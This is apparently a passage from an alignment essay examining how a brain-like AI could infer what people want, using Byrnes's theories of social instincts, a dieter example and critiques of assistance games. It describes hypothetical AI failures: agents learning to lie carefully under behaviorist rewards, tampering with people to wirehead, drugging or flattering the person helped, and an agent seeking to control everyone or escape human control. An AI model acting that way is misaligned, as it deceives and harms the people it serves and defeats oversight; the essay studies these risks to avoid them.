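Suppose the observer can read everything, including the innate reward a person would get from any experience and the value they give to any plan. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would favour taking it, but they choose plans using their value function, which is against it. Some people go further and change their own rewards to match their values. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone.

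Byrnes uses this as an example of an alignment failure. Learning is supposed to make the value function approximate the reward function, but here the two differ. A programmer who had written the reward function would consider this a fault, though the person thinks it is sensible. The architecture is the same on either view, so knowing it doesn't show whether the person is making a mistake.

Nearly everyone would favor the value function in this case, but a helper that always followed it would get poor results in other cases.

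| Person | Reward function favours | Value function favours | What a friend would probably say the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids an addictive drug | Taking it | Avoiding it | To avoid it |
| Avoids all dogs after one childhood bite | The company of friendly dogs | Avoiding them | To lose the fear |
| Vows to diet, then orders cake | Cake, and perhaps the admiration that comes with being slim | The diet on Monday, cake on Thursday | Friends disagree |

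The value function of the person who fears dogs reflects one bad experience, and because the person avoids dogs, no later experience corrects it. The dieter's value function favors whatever the dieter is about to do. A helper that relied on it on Thursday evening would bring the cake and never detect a lapse, much like a helper that assumed people are rational.

The reward function doesn't change between Monday and Thursday, so it may look like a better target. Butlin examines this possibility in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). People value things in many ways, such as choosing them, judging them good, enjoying them and being innately disposed to find them rewarding. Butlin sees some appeal in the innate disposition, because everything else a person values is learned from it and depends on their circumstances. A life with a lot of innate reward would probably include good food, real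 friendships and little pain. If making progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers think, it would also include knowledge and skill.

Butlin also gives several reasons for doubt. In the standard theory, rewards reach the learner as an input, so electrical stimulation of the brain might provide a very rewarding life that hardly anyone would call good. If reward is the same thing as pleasure, a machine that simulated pleasant experiences would provide an equally rewarding life. People may also have no single reward function, because psychologists widely accept that people learn values through more than one system, and these systems might use different rewards. Reinforcement learning may even be a poor model of how people come to value things, in which case the agent is wrong to assume that they share its architecture.

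Despite these doubts, there is still progress. Theorem 1 allows every possible reward function, whereas an agent that really does share our architecture has to choose between only a handful of quantities, which people can argue about. Butlin would choose by asking whether a life that scored highly on the measure would be good for the person living it, checked against philosophers' lists of goods such as friendship, pleasure and achievement. A designer who applied this criterion would need a view of the good life before the agent had inferred anything about anyone. The dieter may not share that view, and may care more about being slim than about anything on the list.

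## Innate social signals as labels for a learned human model

A helper will rarely have recordings of the dieter's brain, but it can see the dieter's face. When the dieter winces at the memory of Thursday's cake, a friend notices at once and feels some of the discomfort too. Byrnes thinks innate circuits in the friend's brain produce this reaction. If so, those circuits can distinguish the dieter's feelings from everything else the friend has learned about the world. A brain-like agent with similar circuits would have a few labels in its human model that no designer added by hand.

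### Finding a person in an unlabelled model

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an essay in his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes imagines being stung when an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. As with the blundering scientist's shame, the reaction comes from innate circuits that do not represent what has happened. The question of how these circuits respond to the right patterns is Byrnes's *symbol grounding problem*. Engineers face the same problem when they try to work out which variables in a trained system, if any, stand for a person or for what the person wants. AI safety researchers call this version *ontology identification*.

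The genome can't specify the right neurons in advance, so the brain has to learn the connection, and to do that it needs a signal that shows when the connection is correct.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the genome can't locate a learned concept such as "death" in the brain, just as programmers can't write code before training that will find the concept "tree" in the trained network. The genome can connect a detector for cute faces to the retina, because it determines where the cells of the retina go, but it can't build a detector for thoughts about death, family or sunk costs. Turner argued that the genome can't rely on the brain always storing such concepts in roughly the same place, because people who are blind from birth organise their brains very differently and still care about others. He put the chance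 that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind at about 3%.

A critical reviewer answered that evolution built the older circuits before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. Concepts that matter for survival would then be tied to the older circuits from the start, which is why just thinking of an armed stranger can set off fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. Another reader suggested that the genome could store a few crude examples of a thing, and the grown brain could search for whichever neuron responds to all of them. Turner thought this was possible in theory but unlikely to work in practice.

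In both suggestions, a crude innate signal marks some moments as relevant, and learning finds the concept that goes with them. Baby geese may provide a simple example. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they fix on a conspicuous object and then follow it around. Byrnes proposes that an innate detector for roughly mother-like shapes trains a predictor during those hours, after which the predictor stops learning. The detector is so crude that geese sometimes fix on a boot or a box, but in nature the object is usually their mother.

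### From a wince to a signal

Another person's feelings are harder to find than a mother, because they have no shape or colour. Byrnes gives his hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first published in 2024 and last revised in May 2026. Applied to the friend and the dieter, it has four steps:

1. Innate detectors in the friend's brainstem respond to rough signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They trigger a *social attention reflex*, which is as fast and involuntary as a startle.
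2. *Short-term predictors* learn which patterns in the world-model tend to come with an innate signal. The pattern alone can then set off the reaction, so the reflex can also occur when the friend merely thinks of the dieter.
3. One type of predictor receives only the friend's concepts of bodily feelings, and learns only while the friend is attending to their own body. It finds the concept that goes with the innate signal for pleasure or displeasure. Byrnes calls it an *interoceptive concept finder*.
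4. When the friend notices the dieter, the reflex briefly turns attention away from the friend's own body. The concepts of feeling then settle on whatever fits the dieter, and a wince activates "displeasure". The predictor sends a displeasure signal to the steering subsystem through a gate that opens only during the reflex, which marks the feeling as someone else's.

The friend must already associate winces with displeasure. According to Byrnes, people can learn this association by noticing what they themselves do when they feel something, and then use it in reverse to infer other people's feelings from their behavior.

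The hypothesis depends on the third step's restriction on when the predictor learns. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argued that feelings that spill over from oneself to others soon disappear, because learning corrects them. Here the predictor can't correct its response to the dieter's wince, because it isn't learning at that moment. It trains only on the friend's own feelings. Byrnes compares the predictor to a linear probe, a simple model that AI researchers train to read one concept out of a neural network.

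The echo lasts a fraction of a second and signals to the steering subsystem only that someone else seems pleased or displeased. Other innate circuits determine the reaction, which need not be kind.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes's main example of such a circuit can be written roughly as

reward = (friend or enemy) × (importance) × (how pleased the other person seems)

The first factor is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, so an enemy's misery feels good. The second is how much the observer's arousal jumps when they notice the person. Someone may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss, yet react much more to the boss's displeasure because more depends on it. Multiplying the two factors is only approximate, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can feel bad by itself.

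In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's rewards into four types:

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

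One circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval because it responds strongly when someone makes eye contact or says "hey", and the other person is usually thinking about you then. If they look pleased, you learn to want whatever pleased them about you. Byrnes adds that people can get a weaker version of this reward by imagining how they look to others, which he thinks they may do thousands of times a day. He equates the result with pride.

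Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on things visible from outside, such as actions or the state of the world. Points for winning a game are an example. Sympathy and approval rewards are "non-behaviorist" because they also depend on what the agent's world-model represents. If you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you get a reward even though nothing outside your head has changed.

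He considers this difference very important for safety. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, so an agent trained on it will learn to lie carefully. A reward that depends on the agent's belief about how the dieter feels could still discourage a secret harm, but only if the belief is right and the agent is thinking about the dieter at the time.

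### What has been found and what is conjecture

Byrnes has little doubt about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels fairly good about the control of attention and the echoes of feeling, but regards the specific circuits for sympathy and other instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best. That ordering seems right. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* draws on existing research on visual detectors in the brainstem and supervised learning in the amygdala, and studies of rodents have found groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control innate social behaviour. But nobody has shown that these parts work together in the way he describes.

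Two experiments with rats fit the account. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats released a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. But Byrnes points out that neither result requires rats to echo each other's feelings. Rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats might simply find that squeak rewarding.

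USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which participants came to care more about someone after researchers linked that person's joy to a reward for the participants. The effect continued after the rewards stopped. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that good experiences move a person towards the "friend" end of the scale, although ordinary association might explain it equally well.

The friend–enemy scale is a conjecture. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that as far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons behind it. He models it on hunger, where one group of cells is active in a hungry animal, another is active in a full one, and each group inhibits the other. He can also only guess where the social attention reflex is. He suggests looking for it by finding the cells that detect faces, then studying the cells they send signals to, one by one.

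A simpler theory is that people are born with detectors for other people's expressions. If so, engineers could simply train a smile detector and connect it to the reward function. Byrnes doubts that such detectors are the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. Blind people can hear laughter and sobbing, though, so his argument doesn't exclude innate detectors for those sounds.

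If he is right about the general design, programmers might be able to copy it. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a behaviour-genetics critique of views like Turner's, guesses that describing our innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

### Did the dieter enjoy it?

Byrnes proposed these circuits to explain why people care about one another, not as a method for inferring preferences. But the same signals could help a brain-like agent infer the dieter's preferences, because they give evidence of how an act felt to the person that doesn't depend on how often the person chooses it.

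Suppose two dieters both order cake on four evenings out of five. One regrets it and the other doesn't, so a record of their orders can't distinguish them. Now suppose the agent expects to detect displeasure on 60% of the mornings after cake if the person regrets it, and on 20% if they don't, since people have bad mornings for other reasons. If it detects displeasure on three mornings out of five, the odds in favour of regret rise by a factor of

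(0.6³ × 0.4²) / (0.2³ × 0.8²) = 6.75

Theorem 1 still applies, because a wince is also behaviour. The dieter's wince would also fit a planner that winces whenever things go well. Byrnes's mechanism excludes this planner by assuming that a feeling has much the same outward signs in the person as in the agent, and the friend–enemy factor introduces the further assumption that a friend's displeasure is bad. Both assumptions are normative, or close to it. They seem easier to trust than the assumption that people usually choose what they want, since few people who say they regret eating the cake are actually pleased they ate it.

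The first assumption may be hard to apply to an artificial agent. The agent has no face, so it can't learn from its own case what a wince means. It would have to learn this from other evidence, such as what people say about their feelings. The example of blind people suggests there is more than one way to learn it. The agent also needs an innate signal that resembles human displeasure, and the predictor can't find one unless the programmers built it in.

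The signal is also very coarse. Byrnes holds that innate circuits can respond to what someone seems to feel, but not directly to what they see or think, because the steering subsystem has no concept of a saxophone or a diet. It can register that the dieter is unhappy on Friday morning. The world-model has to infer, through its usual process of prediction, whether the dieter is unhappy about eating the cake, being on a diet or the price of the cake.

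### Faked feelings and feelings at the wrong time

People can hide displeasure and fake pleasure. Byrnes notes that if you care about someone's feelings, they can influence you by displaying the right ones. For example, a dieter who has learned that an AI helper brings cake to anyone who looks miserable has a reason to fake misery. Traces of a hidden feeling sometimes show in a brief, involuntary expression, which people rarely notice but an AI that studied faces closely might. That would make the AI harder to fool, though some people may not want a helper that can see what they are trying to hide.

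Even sincere feelings change with time. Suppose a dieter enjoys cake on Thursday and regrets it on Friday. An agent that observes only Thursday will conclude that cake is good for the dieter. An agent that observes both days still needs a discount factor to weigh the regret against the pleasure, which sympathy doesn't provide.

A pleasant feeling is also not always what a person wants on reflection. Byrnes says that sympathy reward gives people some motivation to put an unhappy person into an experience machine, which would simulate a pleasant life, or to slip a perfect antidepressant into their drink. A helper guided only by sympathy might drug the dieter to remove the regret. He thinks approval reward usually prevents people from doing this, because we don't want to be seen as someone who would.

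Approval might therefore be better evidence than pleasure of what the dieter endorses. The helper would ask, in effect, whether the dieter would approve of it bringing the cake. The dieter would be angry at the idea on Monday and grateful on Thursday, so approval also depends on the day, but it at least concerns the act of helping, which is what the helper has to decide about. However, relying on approval also gives the helper a reason to flatter the dieter.

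### Switching sympathy off

Sympathy can fail even when the other person's feelings are obvious. *Social drives 1* lists five ways this can happen. The observer may not be thinking about the person, or may see them as a thing or an automaton (the usual meaning of dehumanisation), regard them as an enemy, find them unimportant, or wrongly believe they are doing well.

Sympathy also gives people a motive to cause these failures, because watching a friend suffer hurts and looking away stops the pain. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, and suggests that approval reward and anxiety are part of the reason. A reader worried that people would cheat more directly, by persuading themselves that the friend is happy. Byrnes answered that a world-model learned by prediction limits what people can believe, so someone who knows the friend is miserable can't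 just decide to think otherwise. He accepts that people do deceive themselves indirectly, through motivated reasoning.

It is unclear how often cruelty involves seeing people as less than human. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, attribute biased judgements about other groups' emotions to a preference for one's own group. In Byrnes's terms, that makes the friend–enemy scale a more likely cause than a failure to recognise someone as a person. But the scale may be too simple. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that one can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still want that soldier's side to lose. Byrnes has suggested in a similar case that the same person can seem a friend or an enemy depending on where one's attention is, and that these impressions can alternate quickly. This may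 be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

Nautilus' *No, You Can't Feel Sorry for Everyone* argues that love for one's own group and hatred of others have the same basis in the brain, and that compassion for everybody on Earth is psychologically impossible. An AI needn't have that limit, because its programmers could leave out the "enemy" half of the scale and give every person the same fixed importance. Stopping the AI from looking away would be harder, because any agent that finds people's suffering unpleasant can gain by not learning about it. This is a serious defect in a source of evidence for a helper, which would lose the evidence exactly when it was doing harm.

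An agent may also feel sympathy for things that don't warrant it, such as a teddy bear. It may also want for people what it would enjoy itself. For example, an agent that likes order might lock every kitchen cupboard and feel pleased for the dieter.

### Five doubts about assistance games

An alternative is to have the agent play an assistance game. When a reader asked Byrnes how his work relates to that approach, he said he welcomed many approaches to designing reward functions, but tentatively gave five reasons for doubting that inverse reinforcement learning or assistance games would help with the problems that worry him.

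Byrnes's first reason is ontology identification. An assistance game starts with a person who takes actions and has a reward function, but a brain-like agent would have to find that person among its unlabelled patterns. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant did not have this problem, because the software recorded which moves were the person's. A defender can reply that a good world-model almost certainly contains some concept of a person, and that people could locate it with examples. Byrnes finds a little hope in programs that learn to translate between two languages without paired sentences, by matching the structure of one language to that of the other.

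The second is wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward. If the reward depends on a person, the agent may tamper with the person. The best reply is that assistance games keep θ fixed, but as in the example of the cake by the front door, this protects the person only if the human model accounts for the agent's influence. The third is fully updated deference. Designers can respond by fixing part of the human model by hand, but the model will then be wrong about some people.

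Fourth, Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI would not be compatible with these methods, and that compatible algorithms would be much less powerful. AssistanceZero's success is some evidence against this, but its world was a small grid with known rules. Both positions remain largely guesses because nobody has built a brain-like AGI.

Finally, he doubts that we make progress on the risk from superintelligence by building an AI that learns what a particular person wants to do right now and then wants the same thing. The coffee example showed that this describes inverse reinforcement learning fairly, but it fits assistance games less well, since they also count rewards over the whole game. This reply is weaker for someone like the dieter, whose wants on Monday and Thursday may not come from any single reward function.

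The first doubt matters most here because the other four hardly arise until the agent has found a person to assist. It also applies to Byrnes's own alternative.

### Training a detector for "helpful"

The short-term predictors in a brain learn to predict innate reactions such as salivation or the release of stress hormones. Byrnes calls them *Thought Assessors* when they score a thought or plan. Programmers could choose different ones for an AI, such as "this plan involves me being helpful" or "this plan does not involve deceiving anyone". They might train these assessors by showing the agent many videos, labeled second by second to show when someone is being helpful or deceptive. The assessors would learn which patterns in the world-model go with each label. Before using the agent, the programmers would freeze the assessors and base its rewards on their scores. Byrnes also suggests adding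 about 30,000 assessors that don't affect reward, one for each word in the dictionary, so people can get a rough idea of what the agent is thinking about.

The scores need to be combined carefully. Suppose one plan scores 20 for better solar panels and −5 for honesty, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the dishonest plan by 15 to 8, but a rule that first rejects any plan with a negative honesty score favours the second plan.

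This approach replaces innate signals with human labels, so people only have to recognise helping instead of writing down a definition of it. For the dieter, though, labellers must decide whether a video of a friend hiding the cake shows help or interference, and people would disagree about that. The labellers' decision is the normative assumption. The agent will also learn any errors they share, such as taking people to be more rational than they are.

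Byrnes considers two further problems unsolved. The first is that the videos show other people. If the agent watches Alice deceive Bob and learns that this is bad, it may come to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes would be glad to hear that an AGI dislikes being deceptive, but if it disliked *people* being deceptive, he would want it shut down before it escaped human control. An agent that dislikes people being deceptive has a reason to control everyone who might lie. Likewise, an agent that wants the dieter to be helped by whatever means may take over the dieter's kitchen, while one that wants to be helpful may stop when asked.

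He calls this the *first-person problem*. Engineers might solve it by finding the agent's concept of itself in the world-model, but that again requires ontology identification. Human instincts may provide a clue, because they turn facts about others into personal motives. For example, someone whose friends all wear green lipstick may start to want some. As a fallback, engineers could let the agent act and then label its actions, but this is dangerous while its motives are still wrong, and the labels would again mark only the lies that people catch.

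The second problem is that any learned concept fails in some situations. Byrnes considers an agent that wants "human flourishing", which in its world-model is a loose bundle of associations. If the agent were very powerful, it would look for the future that best matches the bundle. It might prevent society from ever changing, since change would worsen the match, or replace people with something like an endless game of The Sims. Armstrong uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept sensibly to new cases.

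Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting when a concept is breaking down. The detectors might start to disagree in new ways, or the agent's estimate of a plan might swing between good and bad as it considers different aspects of the plan. The dieter's two instructions would probably cause this kind of swing, since bringing the cake on Thursday looks helpful given one instruction and unhelpful given the other.

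He has no good answer for what the agent should do next. It could reject any plan it is unsure about, but an agent that is always unsure does nothing useful, and its programmers would be tempted to make it less cautious. It could shut itself down and print out its internal state, but people probably couldn't interpret it well enough. Or it could want to ask, as a considerate person would.

Wanting to ask is itself a learned concept, though, and may fail when the person is drunk or the question is leading. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an agent that starts out helpful enough would want to correct its own mistakes about helping. Byrnes leans towards pessimism, because the agent's idea of what it means for someone to want something could drift along with everything else. The agent would also have to choose when to ask the dieter, who will give one answer on Monday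 and another on Thursday.
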